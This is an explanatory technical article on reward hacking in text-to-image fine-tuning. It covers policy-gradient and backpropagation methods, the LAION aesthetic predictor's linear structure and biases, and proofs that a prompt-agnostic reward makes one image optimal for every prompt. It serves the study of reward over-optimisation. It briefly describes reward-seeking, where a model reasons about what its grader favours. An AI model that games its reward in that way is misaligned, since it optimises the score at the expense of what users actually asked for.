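# Reward hacking in text-to-image fine-tuning: how an aesthetic score that ignores the prompt can be maximised by one image or an adversarial pattern

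## How text-to-image models are fine-tuned on a reward

A text-to-image model is a neural network that generates a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Developers usually train such a model in stages. It first learns from a very large collection of captioned pictures, many of them from the web. In a later stage, called reward fine-tuning, a second program called the reward model scores each generated picture, and training adjusts the image model to raise the scores. The image model before this stage is called the base model. Reward fine-tuning can make pictures more attractive or more faithful to the prompt, but the image model can also reach high scores with pictures that nobody wanted. Researchers call this failure reward hacking, or reward over-optimisation.

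### From noise to a picture

Most current image models are diffusion models or their close relatives, flow-matching models. To train a diffusion model, a program adds random noise to a captioned picture, anywhere from a trace to enough to hide the picture completely. The network then estimates the noise from the noisy picture, the caption and the noise level, and the training loss is the error in that estimate. The network learns to use the caption because it makes the noise easier to estimate. For example, a grey smear is easier to interpret if the caption mentions an elephant.

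To generate a picture, the model runs the process backwards in T steps, often 50. We write c for the prompt and θ for the network's weights.

1. The sampler draws an array of pure random noise, x_T. The random seed is the number that fixes this draw.
2. At step t the network reads the current array xₜ, the prompt and the step number, and computes μ_θ(xₜ, c, t), its estimate of a slightly cleaner array.
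3. The sampler adds a small dose of fresh noise, of a size σₜ set in advance, and the result is xₜ₋₁.
4. After T steps, x₀ is the finished picture.

*Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) treats each denoising step as a random draw from a Gaussian (bell curve) with mean μ_θ and variance σₜ². The same prompt therefore gives different pictures with different random seeds. Stable Diffusion, the base model in much of the 2023 work, applies these steps to a compressed version of the picture, which a decoder turns into pixels after the last step.

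This training does not optimise for beauty. A network that estimated the noise perfectly would reproduce its training pictures in their original proportions, including dull snapshots. In *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) argue for a further stage of training because a model that faithfully reproduces diverse web images does not produce only pleasing ones. In *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) add that web captions differ from what users type, and that the resulting faults include wrong numbers of objects, distorted limbs and styles far from mainstream taste.

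Some developers deliberately keep the early stage of training broad. *Krea 2 Technical Report* (Lee, Millon and colleagues) describes a released image model for which the developers used quality scores only to remove extremely poor pictures, on the grounds that an automatic filter would count deliberate blur as a defect. They trained the model to make attractive pictures in later stages, first on a small hand-picked set of images, then on human preferences, and finally with reward fine-tuning.

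### The objective

Reward fine-tuning replaces the noise-estimation loss, wholly or in part, with a different goal:

J(θ) = E[ r(x, c) ], with c drawn from p(c) and x drawn from p_θ(x | c)

Here p(c) is the distribution of training prompts, which the developers choose. The finished picture is x (x₀ in the sampling steps), and p_θ(x | c) is the distribution of pictures that a model with weights θ produces for prompt c across all seeds. The reward r(x, c) is the reward model's score for x under prompt c, and E means the average. Training searches for the weights θ that maximise J, the average reward. In practice, the training code estimates J by drawing some prompts, generating a few pictures for each and averaging the scores.

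The formula works with any reward r. Black and colleagues used the picture's file size after JPEG compression, as well as more useful quantities. ImageReward, which Xu and colleagues built from human comparisons, takes both the picture and the prompt as input, so it is a prompt-aware reward. Other scorers take only the picture, which makes their reward r(x) the same for every prompt, or prompt-agnostic. The most widely used of these is the LAION aesthetic predictor, which estimates how highly people would rate a picture's looks. Many methods also subtract from J a penalty for moving away from the base model, called the KL penalty.

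### Policy-gradient fine-tuning

Raising J is difficult because nobody can compute exactly how likely a diffusion model is to produce a given finished picture. That would require adding up the probabilities of every path through the intermediate arrays that ends in that picture. Denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO), the method of Black and colleagues, instead uses the likelihoods of single steps, which can be computed exactly because each step is a Gaussian with a known mean and spread.

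DDPO treats the making of a picture as a game of T moves. The situation before each move consists of the prompt, the step number and the current array; the move, or action, is the choice of the next array. The reward is zero until the last move and r(x₀, c) after it. One round of training goes like this:

1. The current model generates a batch of pictures, 256 in the experiments of Black and colleagues, and the program stores every intermediate array.
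2. The reward model scores the finished pictures.
3. The program subtracts from each score the mean for that prompt and divides by the standard deviation. If one prompt has produced scores of 5, 6, 6 and 7, they become roughly −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4.
4. An update to the weights makes every step on the way to an above-average picture more likely, and every step on the way to a below-average one less likely.
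5. The program discards the batch and starts again with the new weights.

The update follows the gradient, the direction in which J rises fastest:

∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ ∇ log p_θ(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c) · r(x₀, c) ]

For a Gaussian step, the term ∇ log p_θ moves the network's estimate μ_θ towards the array that the sampler happened to draw. When a run of lucky noise has led to a high-scoring picture, training builds a little of that luck into the network, and when the noise has led to a poor picture it pushes the estimate the other way. (A variant takes several small updates from one batch, reweighting the samples and capping how far each update can go.)

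The method uses only the reward model's scores, so the rewards could come from a neural network, a file-size counter or a human rater. It needs many images because it can learn which changes help only by generating images and scoring them.

### Reward backpropagation

If the reward model is itself a neural network, a program can use calculus to find how to adjust the image model's weights to raise the score, with less computation. It calculates how a small change in each pixel would change the score, then traces that dependence back through the decoder and the denoising steps to the weights. Training this way is called reward backpropagation.

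Reward Feedback Learning, or ReFL, came with the ImageReward scorer. Xu and colleagues first looked at when a picture becomes good or bad. They took a 40-step sampler, had the network jump straight from various intermediate steps to a guess at the finished picture, and scored the guesses. Up to about step 15 all of them scored low. Between steps 15 and 30 the better ones began to stand out, and after step 30 the scores generally separated good pictures from bad. ReFL therefore works near the end:

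1. Starting from fresh noise, the model denoises as usual up to a randomly chosen step between 30 and 40, and the program keeps no record for the gradient.
2. The model takes one more step, this time with a record, and jumps from there to a guess at the finished picture.
3. The reward model scores the guess, and the program sends the gradient of the score back through that one step into the weights.
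4. The program also takes a training step on ordinary captioned pictures with the old noise-estimation loss, which keeps the model from overfitting to the reward too fast.

Direct Reward Fine-Tuning (DRaFT) scores the finished image rather than an estimate of it. The basic version backpropagates the reward gradient through all 50 sampling steps. Clark and colleagues found that gradients tend to explode over that many steps, and that backpropagating through only the last K steps worked better and used less compute. K = 1, which uses only the final step, was the most compute-efficient. A variant called DRaFT-LV makes a couple of copies of the finished image, adds a little noise to each, repeats the last step on each copy and sums the gradients. This made training about twice as efficient as K = 1.

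In the ReFL paper, Xu and colleagues report that training on the final step alone was very unstable and gave bad results, so they pick the step at random. Clark and colleagues had no such trouble in the DRaFT paper. Training on only the last step can change a picture's whole composition because the same weights are used at every step. When Clark and colleagues switched on the fine-tuned weights for only part of the sampling run, they found that the training had also affected steps well before the end.

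To save memory, DRaFT uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to each adapted layer. The layer multiplies its input by W₀ + BA instead of W₀, where W₀ is the original weight matrix, B is a tall, thin matrix and A is a short, wide one. For a 1,000 by 1,000 weight matrix and a rank of 4 (the width of B and the height of A), this reduces the number of trainable weights from a million to 8,000. Because the correction is separate, a user can also scale it down to bring the model part of the way back to the base.

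On the LAION aesthetic predictor, DRaFT raised scores more than 200 times faster than DDPO. But the reward gradient it follows points towards any pixel changes that raise the score, whether or not a person would notice or like them. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier conjecture that backpropagation methods are more prone to reward hacking for this reason. Black and colleagues also saw reward hacking in their own policy-gradient runs.

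### The same objective in 2025 and 2026

DDPO, ReFL and DRaFT date from 2023, and later methods pursue the same objective on newer base models. Flow-matching models normally add no fresh noise between steps, so after the initial noise is drawn there are no random choices for a policy gradient to compare. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) changes the sampler to add noise between steps, then generates a group of pictures for one prompt and compares each picture's score with the group's average. DiffusionNFT instead adds noise to the model's own finished pictures and trains the network towards those with high scores and away from those with low scores. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) applied DiffusionNFT to the recent models FLUX.2-dev and Ideogram-4. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL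 Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (McAllister, Aittala and colleagues, 2026) treats the whole sampling run as a single action.

*Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) describes DDPO, DRaFT, Flow-GRPO and later methods as maximising expected reward while keeping the model close to a reference model. Krea 2 was fine-tuned in this way before release, mainly on an aesthetic reward.

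### What counts as reward hacking

Hong and colleagues define reward hacking as optimising an imperfect proxy for a goal in a way that makes performance on the goal itself worse. A rising score therefore doesn't show whether performance on the goal has improved or worsened, so that must be measured separately.

Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval, a test in which an object detector checks whether a picture has the right objects in the right number, colour and place. Accuracy rose from 63% to 95% both with and without a KL penalty. They also measured image quality with a held-out reward, a separate scoring network that was not used in training. It gave the base model 4.07, the model trained with the penalty 4.01 and the model trained without it 2.77. The run with the penalty appears to have made the model better at the task, while the run without it reached the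 same accuracy by making the pictures worse.

An unwanted change in style is not always reward hacking. When Black and colleagues rewarded pictures for matching prompts such as "a dolphin riding a bike", the pictures matched better but also turned into cartoons. Nobody had asked for cartoons, but the reward did improve the match, which was its purpose. Ban and colleagues found that their rewards pushed pictures towards photorealism even when the prompt explicitly asked for a cartoon, and they count that as reward hacking. It seems fair to call a drift in style hacking once it overrides something the reward was supposed to protect.

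Reward hacking also does not require a model to reason about its reward. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes it from reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what its grader will favour and acts on the answer. His example of hacking without seeking is a well-known game-playing program that steered a boat in circles to collect points but had no concept of a reward. An image model of the kind described here has no such concept either. It turns noisy arrays into cleaner ones and doesn't receive the scores, which the training procedure uses to adjust the model's weights so that its images score higher.

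In image models, damage to content and variety takes three forms:

- **Semantic collapse** is the loss of what the prompt asked for. Someone types "a red bicycle" and gets a misty lake; a second try gives a different lake.
- **Diversity collapse** is the loss of variety. Ten requests for a birthday cake bring ten pictures of what is practically the same pink cake, from the same angle.
- **Single-image collapse** is both together. The bicycle, the cake and a request for a post office all come back as nearly the same portrait in golden light, whatever the seed.

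Diversity collapse is the hardest to judge, because successful training also removes some variety. If half of a model's pictures for "a cup left of an umbrella" have the cup on the wrong side, training that removes them makes the outputs less varied. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, describe how an update can make many seeds produce the same successful image, and argue that the loss of the other images and the gain in accuracy are the same change. Held-out rewards can also miss diversity collapse, since they usually score one picture at a time. When Liu and colleagues trained on PickScore, a prompt-aware reward built from human preferences, without the KL penalty, different seeds gave almost identical pictures, but the separate quality ratings did not fall.

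## What an aesthetic score measures and what it cannot see

A reward r is prompt-agnostic if r(x, c) = r(x, c′) for every picture x and any two prompts c and c′. One picture that scores differently under two prompts is enough to show that a reward is prompt-aware.

The LAION aesthetic predictor is prompt-agnostic by this definition, although code that uses it can suggest otherwise. One reward script on Hugging Face takes both a picture and a prompt but computes the score from the picture alone, so a photograph of a lake gets the same score for "a red bicycle" as for "a misty lake".

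JPEG file size is another reward computed without the prompt, though it is unrelated to taste. Black and colleagues fixed every picture at 512 by 512 pixels, so file size depended only on how well the picture compressed. They chose this reward partly because captions rarely mention file size, so a user cannot ask for it in a prompt.

Human preference models that take the prompt as input, such as ImageReward, are prompt-aware, meaning that the prompt makes some difference to the score. That difference may be too small. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found preference models scoring a conventionally pretty picture above a deliberately ugly one that the prompt had asked for.

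Average scores can differ between prompts even when the reward ignores the prompt. If a base model draws grander pictures of castles than of toasters, images for "a castle" will score higher, but only because the pictures differ. DDPO adjusts scores by each prompt's mean and standard deviation, which puts castles and toasters on the same scale. This doesn't make the reward prompt-aware, because within each prompt the picture with the higher raw score still gets the higher adjusted score.

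### A filter for web pictures

The predictor works on a list of numbers, called an embedding, that CLIP computes from the picture. CLIP is a network that OpenAI trained on pictures with their captions. It also computes embeddings for texts, and matching pictures and texts get embeddings that lie close together.

In December 2021 a developer posting as RiversHaveWings (2021) computed CLIP embeddings for a large set of rated photographs and fitted a linear regression, which predicts the rating as a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding. The weights gave a direction in CLIP's space, and changing a generated picture so that its embedding moved in that direction made the picture more attractive. *XPASS-Vis* (2026) suggests that this simple method works because CLIP learned from descriptions in ordinary language, so its embeddings carry cues about subject and style that follow average taste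 much better than the features of networks trained only to label objects.

LAION, the German non-profit that made the predictor, wanted to sort LAION-5B, its collection of more than five billion captioned web pictures. Buschek and Thorp calculate in *Models All The Way Down* that a person working full time would need 781 years to look through it at one picture a second. The first version of the predictor was a linear model trained on a few thousand rated pictures (4,000 in LAION's project notes, 5,000 in its later announcement).

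*LAION-Aesthetics* (Schuhmann, 2022) describes the second version of the predictor, the one researchers now use. Its training data came from three datasets. Simulacra Aesthetic Captions (SAC) contains AI-generated pictures rated by the people making them. Schuhmann added LAION-Logos, a set of logos, so that the predictor could judge pictures with lettering. Aesthetic Visual Analysis (AVA) contains photographs from dpchallenge.com, a photography contest site. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) later traced all three datasets and counted their contents again.

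| Data set | Schuhmann's count | Pictures, Taylor and colleagues | Mean ratings per picture | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 176,000 | 146,372 | 1.2 | 294 AI enthusiasts |
| LAION-Logos | 15,000 | 26,730 | 1.48 | 18 volunteers |
| AVA | 250,000 | 255,530 | 210 | contest photographers |

The two SAC figures are consistent because Schuhmann counted picture-rating pairs, and 146,372 pictures with an average of 1.2 ratings each make about 176,000 pairs. The figures for logos still differ.

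Most of the pictures are photographs, but Black and colleagues, who mention only the 176,000 ratings, note that the highest-rated images were mostly artwork. LAION had seen something similar when it sorted web pictures with the first version, and described those that scored above 8 as "very artistic".

LAION used the second version of the predictor to select overlapping subsets of its pictures with English captions: 1.2 billion pictures scored at least 4.5, 600 million at least 5, and 625,000 at least 6.5. Stable Diffusion's developers trained its first version on the 600 million pictures that scored at least 5. The base model in the DDPO experiments had therefore learned from pictures selected by this predictor before anyone used the predictor as a reward.

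### From a picture to a number

The computation is short enough to follow in full. Public copies of the code, such as IQA-PyTorch's *Source code for pyiqa.archs.laion_aes_arch*, carry it out as follows:

1. CLIP ViT-L/14, a large version of CLIP that reads a picture in tiles of 14 by 14 pixels, turns the picture into 768 numbers.
2. The program divides these numbers by the length of the list (the square root of the sum of their squares). The result, e(x), has length 1, so only its direction matters.
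3. Five linear layers turn the 768 numbers into 1,024, then 128, 64, 16 and finally 1. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds a constant to each result.
4. The last number is the score.

A network of this shape normally has a non-linear step after each layer but the last, usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. In the released code, the ReLU lines are commented out, so the program skips them. Dropout between some of the layers randomly sets values to zero during training but does nothing when the predictor scores a picture.

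Without non-linear steps, the five layers do no more than one layer could. Suppose the first layer turns x into 2x + 1 and the second turns its input y into 3y + 2. Together they give 3(2x + 1) + 2 = 6x + 5, which is again a multiplication and an addition. The same holds for matrices:

W₂(W₁e + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂W₁)e + (W₂b₁ + b₂)

Merging the layers in this way four times leaves a single formula:

score = a·e(x) + b

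Here a is a list of 768 weights, the product W₅W₄W₃W₂W₁, and b is a constant that adds up b₁ to b₅, each multiplied by the weights of any later layers. The dot product multiplies each number in e(x) by its weight and adds the results. A ReLU between the layers would have prevented them from being merged. In the small example, it would give 3·max(0, 2x + 1) + 2, which no single linear formula can match because it stays at 2 for every x below −0.5 and then rises.

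The model page for a copy of the weights by ttj, in *sac-logos-ava1-l14-linearMSE*, lists 928,000 parameters. For scoring, they amount to 769.

*AesRM* (2026) calls the predictor a five-layer MLP (multi-layer perceptron), while NVIDIA's *image.classifiers.aesthetic* calls it a linear classifier. Both descriptions are defensible, but the first suggests a flexibility that the predictor lacks. It gives each number in the embedding a weight that is the same for every picture, so it cannot raise the score for soft focus in portraits and lower it for soft focus in product photographs unless CLIP's embedding already separates the two cases.

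Versions with ReLU predicted the ratings with slightly less error, but in Schuhmann's subjective view the linear model selected the most appealing pictures when he used it to rank LAION-5B.

### The winning direction

Because e(x) always has length 1, a·e(x) equals the length of a times the cosine of the angle between a and e(x), so the score depends only on that angle. The score is highest when e(x) points in the same direction as a, where it equals b plus the length of a.

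Two dimensions are enough to show how this works. Let a = (3, 4), which has length 5, and let b = 1.

| Picture | e(x) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A cat photo | (1, 0) | 3 × 1 + 4 × 0 + 1 = 4 |
| A truck photo | (0, 1) | 3 × 0 + 4 × 1 + 1 = 5 |
| Any picture in the winning direction | (0.6, 0.8) | 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 + 1 = 6 |

The maximum score is 6. The calculation doesn't use the prompt, so a picture at (0.6, 0.8) scores 6 whether the user asked for a cat or a truck.

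The score also leaves out most of what the embedding records. A picture at (−0.28, 0.96) scores 4, the same as the cat photo, although it lies in a very different direction. An embedding of 768 numbers can still vary in 766 dimensions once the score is fixed, so pictures of unrelated things can share a score. Subject matter still affects the score. In the example, the truck scores higher than the cat because its embedding lies nearer to a. Training on the score can therefore push a model towards different subjects as well as a different style.

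Only the last stage of the predictor is linear. CLIP is a deep non-linear network that reduces a 512 by 512 colour picture from 786,432 numbers to 768, so many different pictures can have the same or nearly the same embedding. *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* (2025) argues that CLIP's training encourages it to keep little beyond what helps match a picture to a text, so differences in texture or atmosphere may fade. Many pictures may therefore share the highest-scoring direction, possibly including patterns that no person would admire. It is also possible that no picture reaches that direction exactly, because CLIP may not be able to produce every embedding, and then the picture that comes closest gets the best score.

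LAION averaged the embeddings of pictures in each band of scores, and its search tool could add one of these "aesthetic embeddings" to the embedding of a text query and rescale the sum. This shifted a search for bicycles towards attractive pictures, but the query was still half of the sum. Fine-tuning on the aesthetic score alone has no term for the prompt.

### Whose taste the score records

Taylor and colleagues carried out the most thorough audit so far, examining LAION's own filtered data and then scoring about 330,000 works of art. Of 249,351 pictures from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York, only 177 scored 6.5 or higher, including 72 oil paintings and 60 Japanese woodblock prints. None of the 177 came from the museum's African, Oceanian, Islamic or Egyptian collections.

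Medium probably explains part of that gap. Much of the museum's collection consists of objects, and the predictor tends to give photographs of objects low scores wherever the objects come from. The median score for European sculpture and decorative arts was 4.72, against 4.71 for the department that covers Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania. Taylor and colleagues suggest that a preference for flat, figurative art may account for some of the difference.

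In a set of 81,444 works from WikiArt, an online encyclopedia of mostly Western art, cityscapes had a median score of 5.97 and abstract paintings 4.94. None of the 4,968 abstract paintings reached 6. The predictor gave 6.5 or more to 208 of 214 works by Edouard Cortès, a painter of Paris streets, but to only one of 762 by Picasso.

Taylor and colleagues conclude that the score is better described as a measure of photorealism. That seems too narrow given their own figures. Impressionist paintings had a median score of 5.89, slightly above the 5.87 for Realist paintings, and Hokusai, whose woodblock prints do not look like photographs, had more high-scoring works than any other artist in the museum's collection. A preference for recognisable landscapes, streets and people would fit the results better.

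The audit also found that web pictures whose captions mentioned women were more likely than chance to score above 6.5, while those whose captions mentioned men or LGBTQ+ people were less likely to.

Such preferences might come from the people who rated the images and the person who built the predictor. The 50 most active volunteers supplied 87.4% of the SAC ratings. On dpchallenge.com, Buschek and Thorp looked up the 50 most active reviewers, who had written more than 7.5 million reviews in total. Of the 41 who gave a location, 95% lived in the United States, Canada or Europe. Schuhmann built the predictor alone. In a video that Taylor and colleagues found, he explained that he gave the three data sets equal weight because the result suited his taste.

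According to the audit, contest photographers on dpchallenge.com voted on pictures as entries to a challenge with a set theme, such as skyscapes, so a vote partly reflected how well the photograph suited that theme. The theme acted somewhat like a prompt, but the predictor was trained only on each picture and its average vote. Pictures entered under unhappy themes such as fear tended to get lower votes, so the predictor may have learned to give lower scores to pictures with an unhappy mood.

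The score's agreement with people depends on the people and the pictures. *VIF-Bench* (2026) found a correlation of 0.50 between the score and human ratings of visual quality for 168 generated images, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Baidu, reports 0.31 on 1,000 pictures rated by people with backgrounds in fine art, design and photography. Baidu's own predictor reached 0.76 on the same pictures, but Baidu had trained it on ratings of the same kind, which must have helped. Two other public predictors reached about 0.47, so the LAION score looks weak by current standards.

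Baidu's report also differs from the audit on which images the score favours. In a handful of examples, the LAION predictor rated anime and casual snapshots too high, and the report says the predictor overrates AI-generated pictures in general. The report attributes this to training data from communities of AI-image makers, which is true of SAC but not of the larger AVA set. Both findings can be true, because the audit's museum and encyclopedia of mostly older painting contain little anime, and a single direction in CLIP's embedding space can be fairly close to both a Paris street in oils and a polished cartoon.

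### Ranking pictures and training on the ranking

The predictor did not need the caption for its original job. LAION had already used CLIP to discard web pictures that matched their captions poorly, so every picture that reached the aesthetic filter came with a text that roughly described it. The filter then selected the more attractive pictures, which kept their captions. Fine-tuning on the aesthetic score alone has no such earlier step. The image model makes a new picture for each prompt, and the reward does not check whether the picture matches the prompt.

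Mistakes in the score also matter more when it is used as a reward than when it is used as a filter. A filter that overrates snapshots lets some dull ones into a set of 600 million pictures, but training on a reward that overrates some feature makes that feature more common with each round of scoring. Schuhmann chose the linear model by looking at how it ranked existing pictures. This was a sensible test for a filter, but it didn't show how the model would score pictures that an optimiser would produce later.

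The predictor is also linear in CLIP's space, so moving an embedding in the direction of the predictor's weights always raises the score, however far it gets from the pictures that people rated. The score therefore has no turning point in that space, whereas people may like a little more contrast or golden light but find a lot more excessive.

When Black and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion on the predictor with prompts naming 45 common animals, its pictures changed from lifelike images to artistic drawings, which is roughly what the ratings favoured, but they still showed the animals. *VisualPrompter* (2025), which improves pictures by rewriting the prompt, suggests that training prompt-rewriting systems on the aesthetic score may favour superficial features at the expense of what the prompt means. It infers this from earlier systems trained that way, which had gained more on the score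 than VisualPrompter did, but the comparison did not isolate the reward as the cause.

The same weights are now used to filter training data, to provide a reward for fine-tuning, and to evaluate finished models. NVIDIA still ships them in its data-filtering software. As a reward, they appear in Hugging Face's *ddpo-aesthetic-predictor / aesthetic-model.pth*, which is a renamed copy of the original file, and in GitFront's *aesthetic_scorer.py*, part of a project built on the newer methods DiffusionNFT and Flow-GRPO. *ForgeWM* (2026) and *Autoregressive View Model* (November 2026) both measure aesthetic quality by averaging the predictor's scores across video frames and dividing by ten. A model fine-tuned with the predictor as its reward will do well on this measure whether or not its pictures have improved.

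## Why one image can be the best answer to every prompt

An image model that answers every request with the same picture is useless to the people typing the requests. Under a reward that ignores the prompt, it can also be the best possible model by the measure that training uses. The argument has three steps:

1. Reward fine-tuning searches for the weights that maximise J, the average reward over prompts and pictures.
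2. For any one prompt, the average is highest when the model always produces the top-scoring picture. A model that sometimes produces a picture scoring 6, and could produce one scoring 7, raises its average by switching.
3. A prompt-agnostic reward r(x) gives a picture the same score under every prompt, so the top-scoring picture is also the same for every prompt.

A model therefore maximises J by producing this one picture for every prompt and every random seed, which is single-image collapse.

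Suppose users type only "a bicycle" and "a cake", equally often, and the model can produce only three pictures. A photo of a bicycle scores 5, a photo of a cake scores 5.5, and a painted portrait in golden light scores 7.

| Model | Answer to "a bicycle" | Answer to "a cake" | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | bicycle photo | cake photo | 5.25 |
| Swapped | cake photo | bicycle photo | 5.25 |
| Random | either photo, half the time each | either photo, half the time each | 5.25 |
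| Collapsed | portrait | portrait | 7 |

The collapsed model has the highest average. The faithful model does no better than the swapped one, which gets every request wrong.

### Shuffling pictures among prompts

The faithful, swapped and random models tie because they produce the same pictures overall, half bicycles and half cakes. Let m(x) be the share of picture x in everything the model produces across the training prompts:

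m(x) = Σ_c p(c) · p_θ(x | c)

Since r(x) doesn't change with c, the sum over prompts can be done first:

J = Σ_c p(c) Σₓ p_θ(x | c) · r(x) = Σₓ m(x) · r(x)

The last expression contains no prompt, so two models with the same overall mix m have the same J, however they distribute the pictures among the prompts. This does not hold for a prompt-aware reward, because moving a picture to another prompt can change its score.

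J stays the same as long as the mix of pictures does. If three users in four asked for bicycles, the faithful model would have a J of 5.125 and the swapped model 5.375, because swapping would produce more cakes and cakes score higher. But however faithful a model is, one that never reads the prompt can always match its J by drawing every picture at random from the faithful model's mix.

An aesthetic reward gives no weight to faithfulness to the prompt, either during training or at the optimum. Adding more prompts to the training set doesn't change this, since the result holds for any prompt distribution p(c). DDPO's rescaling of scores within each prompt doesn't help either, because the same image still scores highest for every prompt.

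### Ties, capacity and the path of training

Several pictures might share the top score. If a painted bicycle and a painted cake both had the top score of 7, a model that gave each to the right prompt would be optimal, but so would a model that swapped them. The reward is the same for both models, so it doesn't steer training towards the one that follows the prompts.

What training does with a tie depends on where it starts. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analysed a stripped-down learner that chooses from a fixed list of outcomes and follows the exact gradient of the average reward. For any two outcomes i and j they proved that

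d/dt log(pᵢ / pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

Here pᵢ is the current probability of outcome i, and aᵢ is its advantage, which is its reward minus the current average. Suppose the painted bicycle has a probability of 20% and the painted cake 10%, and both score 2 points above the average. The right-hand side is then 0.4 − 0.2, which is positive, so the bicycle's lead in probability grows even though both have the same reward.

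Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse onto one outcome is unavoidable and describe the growth of the ratio as exponential. That rate seems overstated for outcomes tied for the top score. As the poorer outcomes disappear, the average approaches the top score and the advantages shrink towards zero, so the tied outcomes separate more and more slowly. A training run of ordinary length could easily end with several of them left.

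For an image model, the same equation initially favours images that match the prompt. Given "a bicycle", the base model is more likely to paint a bicycle than a cake, so the equation would favour the bicycle if both scored the same. At first, it favours the bicycle even over a higher-scoring picture of something else. If a painted bicycle has a probability of 1% and an advantage of 2, its term in the equation is 0.02. A portrait with a probability of 0.01% and an advantage of 3 has a term of 0.0003, about 67 times smaller.

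The three-step argument also assumes that the network can represent the optimum. Producing the same picture for every prompt is easy compared with producing the best picture for each of a thousand prompts. If a training set contained only one picture, a network could work out the noise in any array by subtracting a scaled copy of that picture, without reading the prompt. LoRA does not seem restrictive enough to prevent collapse either. Clark and colleagues used rank-8 corrections when they trained on the aesthetic score, and their model still produced very similar pictures.

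Stable Diffusion's decoder cannot produce every array of pixels, so the argument applies to the highest-scoring picture it can produce, which may not be the highest-scoring picture possible. Fresh noise in the sampling steps can make outputs differ slightly, which is one reason to expect nearly identical pictures rather than exact copies.

It is less clear whether training would reach that one image. Policy-gradient methods learn only from pictures the model generates. If the portrait turns up once in 10,000 pictures whatever the prompt, a DDPO batch of 256 contains it about one time in 40, while nearly every batch contains better and worse bicycles to learn from. Reward backpropagation doesn't need the model to generate the portrait by chance, but it improves the current pictures through small changes. It can therefore stop at a picture that no small change improves, even though a completely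 different picture would score higher. Either kind of training could in principle end with a different picture for each prompt.

Images for different prompts probably converge because the same weights generate all of them. An update that raises the score of a cat picture also changes how the model draws dogs and bicycles. Clark and colleagues trained a model on the names of 45 animals with Human Preference Score v2 (HPSv2), a prompt-aware reward, and the style it learned carried over to other subjects. Training with the LAION predictor pushes images in an especially uniform way, because its linear head scores every picture along the same direction in CLIP's embedding space.

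In the same group's runs on the aesthetic score, the pictures improved before they converged. The early pictures still match their prompts because the base model learned to use captions while learning to remove noise, and the first updates mostly change the style. But J does not fall when an update weakens this match, so later updates are not pushed to repair it. ReFL is an exception because it also keeps training on captioned pictures. Pictures that match their prompts after a short run are therefore poor evidence that a longer run would be safe.

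### A dispute over the reward and the objective

Clark and colleagues took the collapse they saw as a sign of deficient rewards. They argued that finding the gaps between what people want and what a reward captures is a crucial step towards fixing the reward, and that methods such as DRaFT help by exposing those gaps quickly.

Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024) quote and reject this view in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. They argue that collapse follows from maximising expected reward, whatever the reward is. Korbak and Perez (2022) had already argued in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that plain reward maximisation also leads to a degenerate distribution in language models.

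The theorem of Jena and colleagues concerns a single prompt c and allows the model to have any probability distribution over pictures. Expected reward is then highest at

p(x | c) = δ(x − x*_c), where x*_c is the picture that maximises r(x, c)

The symbol δ stands for a Dirac delta, a distribution with all its probability at one point. The proof treats the problem as maximising Σₓ p(x)·r(x) while the probabilities add up to 1. A standard technique is to add a constant λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, that acts as a price on probability:

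Σₓ p(x)·r(x) − λ(Σₓ p(x) − 1) = Σₓ p(x)·[r(x) − λ] + λ

Where r(x) is below λ, any probability lowers the total, so p(x) must be zero. If r(x) were above λ anywhere, adding probability there would raise the total without limit, and the probabilities could not add up to 1. So λ must equal the highest score, and only pictures with that score can have any probability. If several pictures tie for the highest score, any division of the probability among them is optimal. The proof assumes that no continuous range of pictures shares the highest score.

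The proof doesn't depend on the training algorithm or on what r measures. It also explains why dropout failed to prevent collapse. Clark and colleagues applied dropout to the aesthetic predictor during fine-tuning, so that random parts of it were missing each time it scored a picture. The pictures still collapsed, even at a dropout rate of 95%. As Jena and colleagues point out, averaging over the random omissions gives another fixed reward, which has its own top-scoring picture. For the LAION predictor, this average may be the same as the original reward. Standard dropout scales up the values it keeps, so if it acts only within linear layers, the average is exactly the original score.

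The proof is sound, but it shows less than its title, "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", suggests. Jena and colleagues use "reward hacking" to mean that a model produces only a very small set of pictures. The more usual definition requires the real goal to suffer, so producing one picture per prompt would count as hacking only if users wanted variety. Someone who needs a single good picture of a bicycle loses nothing if the model can produce only one. The theorem also doesn't establish whether the remaining picture is good. It would be the best possible bicycle under a perfect prompt-aware reward, but it could be the portrait under the aesthetic score.

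The loss of variety can't be blamed on the reward alone, because no change to the scores of individual pictures can restore it. Variety is a property of a set of pictures, so a reward would have to compare pictures with one another, and the theorem doesn't cover such a reward. Clark and colleagues also tried such a comparison, adding a term for the difference between pairs of pictures in the same batch. They measured the difference pixel by pixel and, in another version, with LPIPS, a network that estimates how different two pictures look to people. Neither version satisfied them. A large weight on the LPIPS term increased variety within the batch, but it lowered the aesthetic score and led to overly stylised pictures.

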